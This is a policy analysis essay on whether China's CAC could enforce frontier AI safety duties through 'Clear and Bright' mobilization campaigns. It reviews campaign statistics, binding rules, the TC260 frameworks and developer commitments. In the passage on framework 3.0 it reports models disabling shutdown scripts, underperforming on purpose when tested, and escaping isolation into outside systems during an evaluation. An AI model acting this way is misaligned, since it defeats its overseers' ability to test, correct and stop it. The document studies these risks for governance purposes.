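# Could China Enforce Frontier AI Safety Rules Through Mobilization Campaigns?

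## How Chinese enforcement campaigns work, and what those on AI have enforced

A mobilization campaign (专项行动, "special action") is a time-limited drive in which Chinese authorities concentrate staff, publicity and penalties on one named problem. Governments in China have run such campaigns against problems such as street crime, polluting factories and unlicensed lenders. Since 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, data and public AI services, has also run them against AI abuses, mostly deepfakes, fabricated news, missing labels and unregistered services. No publicly known campaign has yet tried to enforce safeguards on the most capable AI models, so any assessment of whether one could has to start with how campaigns work on more ordinary AI problems.

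A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached at the time, so a model can be at the frontier when it appears and well behind it a year later. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, for example from AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control (失控), in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Developers try to reduce such risks by testing models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to catastrophic harm even if nobody has used them that way, and by restricting models that have them. These risks are a different kind of problem from a fake video of a flood, which an official can find and delete using a phone.

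### Campaigns, routine enforcement, penalties and laws

China has no single AI statute. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026), its rules come from general laws on cybersecurity and data, narrower measures on particular technologies, and technical standards. In routine enforcement, the responsible agency applies these rules continuously through ordinary inspections and penalties. For chatbots, the main routine procedure is filing (备案), in which the CAC assesses and registers a public generative AI service before launch.

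A campaign usually changes how much effort officials put into enforcing existing rules. Every local office learns which violations to pursue first and for how many months, and knows that its superiors will want results. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns* (2011), traced how post-Mao leaders kept using campaigns but put officials in charge of them instead of crowds. The sociologist Zhou Xueguang, writing in 2012, saw campaigns as the central government's way of temporarily interrupting routine administration when it stalls or drifts from its goals.

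A one-off penalty is narrower than either, since it punishes a particular firm for a particular breach. In late April 2026 the CAC announced that three services had failed to label AI-generated content properly. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) identifies the services as the video editor CapCut (Jianying in Chinese), the "Cat Box" app and the "Instant Dream AI" website. Under the CAC's guidance, local internet offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings. In a summons (约谈), a regulator calls a firm to a meeting to warn it or demand changes, often without a formal penalty. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that officials also penalised the individuals responsible.

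In practice these categories overlap. The CAC launched a national AI campaign on 30 April, within days of those penalties, and listed poor labelling among its targets. Earlier in the year it had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items over unlabelled content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) described that operation as a campaign too. The labelling rules had taken effect only in September 2025, so within about eight months companies faced a new rule, a sweep of accounts, exemplary penalties and a national campaign, all covering the same labelling duty.

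### The agencies

China has no dedicated AI regulator. The closest is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a state regulator and, under the name Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. It wrote most of the AI-specific rules, runs the filing procedure and coordinates online enforcement. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and writes most AI safety standards.

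Several ministries are responsible for other parts of AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps write its standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy, and the State Administration for Market Regulation handles unfair competition and misleading claims about AI products. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime, and often works with the CAC, according to Legal 500. Two more ministries might matter more for frontier models than they do for chatbots: the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers export controls on technology, and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service.

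The AI campaigns have visibly used only a small part of this machinery. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reported that the CAC coordinated the 2026 campaign with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies. In its own progress reports, however, the CAC credits its local internet offices and the platforms. The only wider cooperation mentioned there is a multi-department supervision arrangement in Guangdong province. The police may still have done work that was not reported, since fraud cases would normally go to them anyway, but the public record shows one regulator working through its own hierarchy.

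### From signal to closing report

These campaigns belong to a yearly series called Qinglang (清朗, "Clear and Bright"), and each starts as an item in the annual plan. In February 2025 the CAC made AI misuse a central focus of that year's series (China Daily, 2025). It launched the campaign on 30 April, which gave platforms and local offices more than two months of warning. The 2026 campaign also began on 30 April, which suggests that the regulator was following a calendar rather than reacting to an incident.

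The CAC then issues a notice. Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright* (2026), a translation of the notice for another 2026 campaign, on malicious rumours about companies, shows the usual form. In it, the CAC addresses the party committees' internet offices in every province, cites the year's work plan, sets a two-month duration, states the campaign's aims, and breaks four categories of problem into specific tasks. Such a notice is primarily an instruction from one level of officials to the next, although the CAC publishes it so that companies can read it too.

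The April 2026 notice on AI set out a four-month campaign in two phases. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026), a Hong Kong financial news report, gave the phases' official names, which indicate that one covers violations by AI services and the other covers AI-made content. The CAC said that in the content phase it would punish offending accounts, the agencies that manage online influencers, and websites and platforms.

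Companies then inspect themselves. In Beijing the internet office combined platform self-inspection with regular patrols, technical screening and checks on tips, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which carries the CAC's report on the services phase. Self-inspection moves much of the work of searching from the regulator to the firms. It works only to the extent that firms expect someone to check, so the patrols and screening that follow are necessary. Guangdong's office used technical patrols, human review, on-site supervision and summonses. Zhejiang's office ordered more specific repairs, telling firms to improve how their models judge meaning and to run frequent regression tests, which repeat old test questions after each change to see whether a fixed fault has come back. Such orders are examples of rectification (整改), the correction of faults that a regulator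 has found or made the firm find.

The CAC also recruited the public and the app stores. From June 2026 it took complaints through a special reporting page, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area* (2026). Huawei added a check on registration and labelling to its app store's entry review. This check is probably one of the campaign's more durable results, because it can continue after the inspections end.

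While a phase runs, officials publish tallies and examples. On 9 June 2026, the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to make false military information, which it said had damaged the armed forces' image (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). The CAC published the fullest set of examples on 2 September, in its report on the content phase, carried by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The report partly masks account names and has one group of cases for each of the seven targets in the April notice, in the same order, so officials evidently organize the results by their original list.

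That report, published four months after the launch, is also the nearest thing to a closing report for 2026. In it, the CAC wrote about building on a review of the campaign's results and watching for new risks, and it announced no further phase.

### What the AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026 counted

The 2025 campaign ran for three months. Its first phase covered illegal AI applications, labelling and platforms' ability to detect synthetic material, and its final phase covered rumours, false information, pornography and impersonation (China IP Law Update, *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse*, 2025; China Daily, 2025). In June the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reported that "products" included mini-programs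 (small apps that run inside a larger one), ordinary apps and AI agents.

Cities run campaigns too. In March 2026, Beijing's internet office began a one-month campaign against five categories of AI-related misconduct, which MLex's *Beijing authorities step up enforcement against AI abuse* (2026) describes as a more detailed stage of the national clean-up. The four-month national campaign followed at the end of April, with larger numbers almost everywhere.

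| Operation | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, sites or apps dealt with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 national campaign, opening phase (April to June) | over 960,000 | about 3,700 | over 3,500 | MLex |
| Action on unlabelled content (February 2026) | over 543,000 | 13,421 | no figure | TechNode |
| 2026 national campaign, services phase (April to early July) | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 | Xinhua |
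| 2026 national campaign, content phase (to 2 September) | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 | Xinhua |

During the services phase the CAC also took down more than 1,300 product listings and nine open-source datasets.

Between the opening phases of 2025 and 2026, the number of products rose fourfold, the number of removed items about sixfold and the number of accounts about sevenfold. These increases do not show that abuse or control grew sixfold, because four other changes would each have raised the totals even if companies complied no differently. AI-made content had become more common, the labelling rules had come into force, the later phase lasted somewhat longer, and the CAC had widened its list of targets. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning, digital humans and AI agents as additions.

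It is also unclear what the CAC's figures count. The CAC said it had "dealt with" (处置) the 14,000 products, which could mean that they were removed or only changed. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reported this in English as removal. Most of the products can hardly have been large models, since The Next Web reported that only 346 generative AI services had completed the filing by March 2025. Figures from Shanghai also suggest this. By 12 June 2025, the city's office had taken down about 2,700 AI agents and over 820,000 posts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). That would be roughly three quarters of all products and 85% of all items in the national totals that the CAC announced about a week later. Perhaps the two offices counted differently, or perhaps Shanghai, whose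 office supervises Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, really carried out most of the enforcement. If it did, the typical "AI product" of the 2025 campaign was a small agent hosted on somebody else's platform.

The tallies measure activity reasonably well. They show that the CAC can get dozens of offices and most of the country's large platforms to act on the same list within weeks, and in large volume. Measuring compliance would require a different number, such as the share of public AI services operating without registration before and after a campaign, but the CAC published no such figure. One indirect clue is that unregistered services were a target in 2025 and headed the list in 2026. This could mean that the 2025 campaign had little lasting effect, or equally that new services keep appearing faster than anyone registers them, in which case a yearly sweep might be containing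 the problem fairly well.

Penalties on AI companies are harder to trace than the totals. The Next Web mentioned two sets from 2025. Shanghai's office penalised three applications that had operated without completing the filing, and Zhejiang's office ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had skipped its security assessment. The 2026 report on the services phase names no developer as an offender and presents the companies it does name, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as models of good conduct. For the content phase, the CAC listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as the measures for services that refused to correct themselves, but it did not say how large the fines were.

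### Whether any target concerned catastrophic risk

The 2026 notice is the better test because its list is broader. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*, a report from another Hong Kong outlet, reproduced all fourteen targets. The seven in the content phase concerned what people see: vulgarised versions of classic novels and low-grade "digital swill", false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material, harm to minors, fake engagement by automated accounts, and services such as sexual chat, "one-click undressing" or AI fortune-telling.

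The services phase went further up the chain, to the duties of those who build and run AI systems. Its seven targets were:

- failure to register a large model
- weak safety and content-filtering capacity on AI platforms
- unsafe training data
- data poisoning, meaning tampering with training data in order to change a model's output
- missing labels
- use of AI for illegal activities, such as unauthorised face-swapping and voice imitation
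- poor safety management of open-source models

None of the fourteen mentions biological or chemical weapons, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, or loss of control. The term "safety review" in the notice can mislead here, because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". The term appears alongside filtering, and the review concerns whether a platform catches prohibited material, including material that users try to extract indirectly. Zhipu, for example, contributed a system for conversations in which a user's apparent intent reverses over several turns. Training-data security likewise meant keeping bad samples out. DeepSeek built anomaly detection into its data collection to stop hidden manipulation by malicious samples. This is sensible engineering and could in principle help against sabotage, but it would not reveal whether the finished model could assist an attacker.

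Two items come closer. In its report on the services phase, the CAC praised MiniMax (稀宇), a Shanghai developer, for promptly detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. This is real misuse prevention in a field where severe harm is possible, but the CAC presented it as one company's good practice and attached no test, capability threshold or consequence for firms that did less. The other item is the target on open-source models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the model back once it is released, so "safety management" at release might have covered a good deal. The only result the CAC reported under a similar heading was the removal of the nine datasets.

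The same record can be read more favourably. The CAC showed in 2026 that a campaign can press the developers of large models on how their systems behave, as well as on what appears on a feed. It had Zhejiang firms retest their models repeatedly, and it added new technical risks to its list within a year. On this reading, a future notice could add an item on dangerous capabilities, much as the last one added data poisoning, and the usual self-inspections, patrols and reports would follow.

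Campaigns depend on local officials and platform staff knowing what to look for. Registration, labelling and content review were legal duties before the CAC made them campaign targets, and a missing registration or label is easy to establish. "Digital swill" is much vaguer. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the CAC's description includes muddled logic, harmful values and distorted cultural narratives. Offices and platforms still found accounts to punish, because a moderator can watch a video and make a judgement. Officials would have nothing comparable to look at for a dangerous capability, so a campaign against one would need a written duty specifying what developers must test for and what they must do about the result.

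## Which frontier safety rules China has to enforce

Chinese authorities have written a good deal about catastrophic AI risk, but they have put very little of it into binding law. The binding rules mostly govern what public chatbots produce. The passages on loss of control and weapons are in technical guidance and voluntary promises, and nobody faces a penalty for ignoring those. In order of legal force, the norms look like this:

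| Norm | Whom it covers | Duty that bears on catastrophic risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Providers of public services in mainland China | Security assessment and filing before launch, mainly about content | Warning, correction order, suspension; fines under other laws |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | The state | Better risk monitoring and safety supervision | None |
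| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Agent developers | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour | None reported |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety (in drafting) | Suppliers of agents, once in force | Still open | Ban on supplying products that fall short |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 to 3.0 (2024 to 2026) | Nobody formally | Advice on loss of control, weapons knowledge and open models | None |
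| Expert drafts of an AI law | Nobody | Licences or extra duties for high-risk AI | None while they remain drafts |
| Developers' safety commitments (2024 and 2025) | Companies that signed | Safety testing and, for three Chinese firms, a promise to withhold models that are too dangerous | None |

### Binding law

The main binding rules on large models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep prohibited content out of their outputs, and those whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and complete the filing procedure. Officials who inspect a provider can require it to explain its training data and algorithms. If they find a breach, they can issue a warning, order corrections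 or suspend the service, and impose fines where another statute provides for them.

The measures do not require testing for dangerous capabilities. They also exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can train a very capable model and use it internally without being covered. It is unclear whether the measures apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights, since other people run the model and the developer may never operate a service itself.

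The technical requirements behind the filing procedure come a little closer to frontier safety rules. In a 2024 document on basic safety requirements for generative AI, TC260 urged providers to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it prescribed no tests for these risks. The tests it prescribed use banks of questions about prohibited content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and similar topics, so a model could pass all of them and still be capable of helping someone build a weapon.

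Legislators added a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026. The clause commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no new duties. *AI Safety in China #23*, a briefing from the Beijing-based AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, treats the clause as a signal of continued policy attention. The revision also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network-security breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but officials can impose it only on a company that has broken one of the law's other provisions.

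More general cybersecurity rules sometimes apply to frontier developers. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites 2025 measures that require serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities, though not to the public. If a model broke into someone's systems, the incident would be covered, but only after it had happened. Colville also describes a case in which state rules on disclosing software vulnerabilities may have changed a developer's conduct. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had built a public ledger of vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, but later took it down and announced that future findings would appear through state databases. If the rules were the reason, they controlled who learned about the vulnerabilities without limiting the model's ability to find them.

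### The agent policy and the mandatory standard

The May 2026 policy on AI agents is the first document close to regulation to mention loss of control. Agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. They told developers to get better at detecting when an agent misbehaves, stopping it and restoring normal operation, and to guard against data poisoning and manipulated algorithms. The policy also says users should know what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final decision.

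These are sensible engineering duties that a campaign notice could repeat almost word for word, but they are loose. A developer can meet the duty to improve its ability to intervene by adding a stop button, even if the button fails on an agent that is trying to get around it. Reuters called the document both a "policy" and "rules" and mentioned no penalty. To fine a company for falling short, an official would probably have to show that it broke one of the laws above.

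A mandatory standard would change that. Chinese national standards come in three grades: guidance documents (marked GB/Z), recommended standards (GB/T) and mandatory standards (GB). The Standardization Law bans selling or providing products or services that fail a mandatory standard. The Standard reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety by mid-September 2026, and that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expected it to be the world's first of its kind. Drafting, public comment and approval usually take a year or more, and companies then get time to adapt.

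The labelling duty also rests partly on a mandatory standard, and the CAC made that duty a campaign target within months. The agent standard could become a campaign target in the same way. But it covers how agents behave, and could easily leave out whether the underlying model knows enough virology to be dangerous.

### Three versions of the Safety Governance Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework contains the fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk. The committee published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the policy newsletter Geopolitechs, compares the first two versions. It calls version 1.0 a "toolbox" rather than hard law and version 2.0 closer to an instruction manual, with more than thirty measures for different stages of a system's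 life, including kill switches and ways to roll a model back to an earlier version.

The three versions of the framework move from speculation about loss of control to reports of incidents. In 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2.0, it added the possibility that a sudden leap in intelligence would come first, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its governance principles, as The Standard reported. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites incidents in which models rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, performed worse on purpose once they noticed a test, and broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. The last of these appears to refer to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face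 during an evaluation.

TC260 classes this behaviour as an ordinary safety defect of models, alongside hallucination and injection attacks. This matters for enforcement because a regulator can order a company to fix a defect, which it could not do with a speculative scenario about self-aware machines. In the preface, the committee also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, and asks whether humans could lose the ability to foresee and control the technology's pace and direction.

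According to Geopolitechs, versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework both list access to nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge as a risk. In 1.0, TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets. This safeguard covers training data but leaves open whether anyone checks the model's outputs. OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site, says version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate and adds others, such as cognitive warfare and foreign export controls, but this commentator's summary shows little about what TC260 expects a developer to do about a biology-capable model. Version 3.0 itself is specific about cyberattacks. It says that attackers can now launch complex operations through plain-language instructions, and that agents pursuing a legitimate task may form the intention to attack on their own.

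TC260 has given open-weight models more attention in each version of its framework, but it still offers no firm remedy. Version 2.0 warned that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought it significant that TC260 had acknowledged this at all, but found the countermeasure unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Version 3.0 clearly states the core problem, which is that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and the developer cannot repair every copy. The same paragraph criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them, so it gives no reason to prefer closed release.

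Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The drafting process makes this plausible, because the people who would design a campaign helped write the text. According to the official release notice, TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance and brought in the CAC's own data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

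The text itself gives reasons to doubt that they would use it soon. TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and commits itself to *researching* consensus guidelines on catastrophic risk, which implies that it does not think it has them yet. It grades risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, so a model's capability is only one of three factors. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data centre, said that China still urgently needed regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website.

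Such guidance usually becomes enforceable through standards. OhmyNews describes a sequence in which the framework feeds into national standards, the standards feed into sector rules, and companies then grade their own systems. In early 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* named an updated plan for AI safety standards, due from a TC260 working group, as a key sign to watch. For agents, a guidance document on giving each agent its own identity is already an early step in this sequence. There seems to be no equivalent for biological or chemical capabilities.

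Official priorities may explain the difference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted loss of control over very advanced AI as a real risk. The report ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same briefing noted that China's arms control white paper raised only one weapons risk from AI, its combination with dual-use chemicals. Both documents predate the Hugging Face incident, and the case reports in version 3.0 suggest that at least the view of what is near-term has changed since.

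### Drafts of an AI law

A comprehensive AI law could give all this a statutory basis. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but then left it off, and academics have published their own drafts. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 and has revised it since. It centres on a "negative list" of AI products and services for which developers would need a licence. They could offer everything else after a simpler registration. Another group of law professors proposed special duties for "critical" AI in 2024.

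Either design could accommodate frontier safeguards. For example, the government could add models above some capability level to a negative list and require a biological-weapons test for a licence. But these are scholars' proposals, and nobody has to comply with them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported an official as saying that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, and Concordia AI's mid-October 2026 briefing was still covering new expert drafts. Such research usually comes years before a statute, so a campaign in the near future would have to proceed without one.

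### What developers have promised

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test for severe risks and act on the results. The most demanding promise any Chinese company has made, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, originated abroad. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among them. Four more companies joined later, including MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot did not sign.

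The signatories promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed that by the Paris summit of February 2025 they would publish a safety framework explaining this.

A wider group of companies signed the Chinese industry's own commitments, which were less demanding. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed commitments drafted by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. The text included no capability thresholds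 and no promise to hold a model back. The commitments remained voluntary when the alliance restated them around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025.

The Seoul promise is the easiest to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published one. All twelve are Seoul signatories, and none is Chinese. The other eight of the twenty signatories have no listed framework. They include all three Chinese signatories, but also IBM, Mistral and Samsung, so the failure is not limited to China. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers, names frameworks for five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

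The softer promises are harder to check. Colville finds that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov 2026), a Russian trade-press article on Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 model releases had a public risk assessment before launch. A count that large must include many small models and minor updates that nobody would expect to be tested for weapons risks, but it still suggests that developers rarely publish an assessment before release.

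Some Chinese AI companies have improved their safety practices without any rule requiring it. In August 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given this reason for a delay before. Zhipu also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Concordia AI's autumn briefings report a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. These changes are all recent, and the measures for GLM-5.3 and Kimi concern cyberattacks, which Chinese firms can foresee harming them commercially and politically. It is much less clear that any of these firms would delay a model over biological risks.

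The most complete Chinese example of thresholds is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine deployment. Those that cross a "yellow line" need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and if a model crosses a "red line", its development or deployment should stop. The laboratory then tested recent models on seven kinds of risk, including cyber offence, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. It found none over a red line, but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 conference describes a "Shanghai Consensus" in which leading Chinese and foreign researchers also called for red lines. No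 regulator has made the laboratory's lines a requirement.

### Whether a campaign needs a binding rule

It is only partly true that a campaign needs a binding rule, so China may still have something to campaign on.

Officials who want to fine a company or suspend its service have to cite a legal basis, because under the Administrative Penalty Law a penalty without one is void. Companies also need a rule to know what to correct. For example, a compliance team can search its own service for missing labels only because the labelling rule defines what a label is.

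But Chinese authorities have repeatedly acted first and written the rule later, or relied on political instruction throughout. In May 2021 a State Council committee announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and provinces such as Inner Mongolia and Sichuan closed mines within weeks. The national notice that listed mining as an industry to be eliminated came only in September. That July, the Communist Party's central office and its State Council counterpart ordered companies that tutored students in school subjects to become non-profits. The order, a policy document rather than a statute, destroyed most of a large industry within months.

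The Standard reports that Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the generative AI measures, and released major products once the measures took effect that August. No binding text yet required them to wait. They had, however, seen a published draft, knew roughly what the regulator wanted and were waiting for a written rule so that they could launch safely. An unwritten expectation held them back for a few months, but it might not have done so for years.

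In both the mining and tutoring cases, officials could recognise the target without a statute. Bitcoin mines draw a great deal of electricity, and tutoring companies have classrooms and advertisements, so local officials and their superiors could tell whether the order had been carried out. The campaigns needed a recognisable target more than they needed legal force, which they could do without at least for a while. For frontier AI, it therefore seems more useful to ask whether anyone has specified what counts as a violation than whether the rule is binding.

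### A duty to withhold a model that fails a biological-weapons test

Suppose a Chinese developer tests a new model before release and finds that it substantially helps an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. The current rules did not require the test, do not clearly require the developer to report the result, and allow it to release the model. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks they cannot keep tolerable, but without a published threshold, nobody can show that a company has broken that promise.

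Officials who learned of the result could still stop the release. For a public chatbot, they could delay the filing, where they have wide discretion. They could also invoke the Biosecurity Law of 2021, which bars anyone from assisting others in any way to develop or acquire biological weapons. It would be a stretch to apply this to a company that has only published a general-purpose model, with no particular weapon-maker in mind, but the threat might be enough. Most simply, the CAC could summon the company and tell it to wait. China has perhaps a dozen developers near the frontier, all of which depend on official goodwill, and it is hard to imagine one of them releasing the model the next day. The absence of a binding rule is therefore not much of an obstacle to stopping a single known case.

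The same approach does not work in a campaign, which covers many companies whose results the regulator does not know. If the notice only told developers to inspect themselves for biological-weapons risk, each would choose its own test. A company that asked its model twenty crude questions and recorded twenty refusals could report full compliance, while one that hired virologists to probe the model for weeks might have to report a failure, so the campaign would punish the more careful developer. To avoid this, someone has to write down which models the duty covers, which test they must take, what result counts as failure, and whether "withhold" bans offering the model to the public, releasing its weights, or even using it internally.

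Shanghai AI Laboratory's work shows that Chinese institutions could write such a text, and why they might hesitate. If regulators set the threshold at the laboratory's yellow line, most of the models it tested might need controlled deployment, which is hard to reconcile with free downloads. If they set it at the red line, none of those models would have failed. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much of the open-weight industry to put at risk, and a standards committee is unlikely to do that without political backing.

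This text would not have to be law, because TC260 could issue the test as a recommended standard and the CAC could then expect the result in every filing. Legal force would matter more later, when a developer refused to comply, or when the leadership's attention had moved elsewhere and the developer's lawyers began to ask which rule it had broken.

Open weights make the timing of enforcement the harder problem. Campaigns mostly find existing violations and order companies to correct them. This works for a missing label, which the company can add, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. A duty to withhold weights therefore has to be in force before release, even when no campaign is running. A campaign could make companies take that duty seriously and catch those that had skipped the test, but it could not replace a standing requirement. The nearest thing China has to such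 a requirement is its filing procedure, which does not clearly cover developers that publish weights without running a public service in China.

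## Whether inspectors could check for dangerous capabilities

A written duty to withhold dangerous models would help only if someone could tell which models were dangerous. Chinese regulators have several years of practice checking chatbot outputs with question banks and pass marks. There is much less evidence that anyone with official authority checks what a model could help a capable attacker do, which requires a very different kind of test.

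### What makes a target suit a campaign

Campaigns seem to work best when officials can see and count the violations, the firm can correct them within weeks, and everybody knows which firm is responsible. These conditions are an inference from the drives against missing labels, unregistered services, bitcoin mines and tutoring companies, as no Chinese regulator has published such a list. They also fit how a campaign runs, because local staff act on what they can recognise, their superiors compare totals, the drive ends after a few months, and officials need to know which firm to order to make corrections.

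| Feature | Missing AI label | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Anyone who opens the video can see it | Hidden until a skilled tester draws it out |
| Countable | Each unlabelled item is one violation | A judgement about one model, with few models to judge |
| Quick to correct | The firm adds the label | Filters take days and retraining takes months; nobody can recall published weights |
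| Attributable | Usually clear | Clear for the original developer, unclear for modified copies |

The counting problem is probably worse than it looks, because nearly all frontier developers have their headquarters in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou or Shenzhen. Every provincial office can find unlabelled videos or unregistered apps to add to a national total, but an office in Gansu would have no frontier model to inspect. It would still have to report to Beijing, and the easiest way to fill the report would be to look for chatbots that answer questions about explosives. Those chatbots are worth fixing, but the totals would rise without anybody having examined a frontier model.

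Correcting a dangerous capability is also less final than correcting a label. A firm that runs a model on its own servers can add filters quickly, but removing the underlying knowledge is hard. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University found that many methods for making a model "unlearn" harmful material only suppress it, and that a little retraining brings it back. A campaign could therefore fix the firm's own chatbot but leave the harmful material recoverable by anyone able to retrain the model.

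Attribution is the only part of inspection that is easy for frontier models. Training one costs so much that few firms can do it, and the regulator knows them all. But anybody can modify an open-weight model and publish the result under another name, which makes its origin harder to trace.

### The content test in the filing procedure

The filing procedure already includes a test that suits campaigns well. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out the details and took effect that November. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have to submit their keyword lists and test questions when they register, so AI Safety in China treats it as a de facto requirement.

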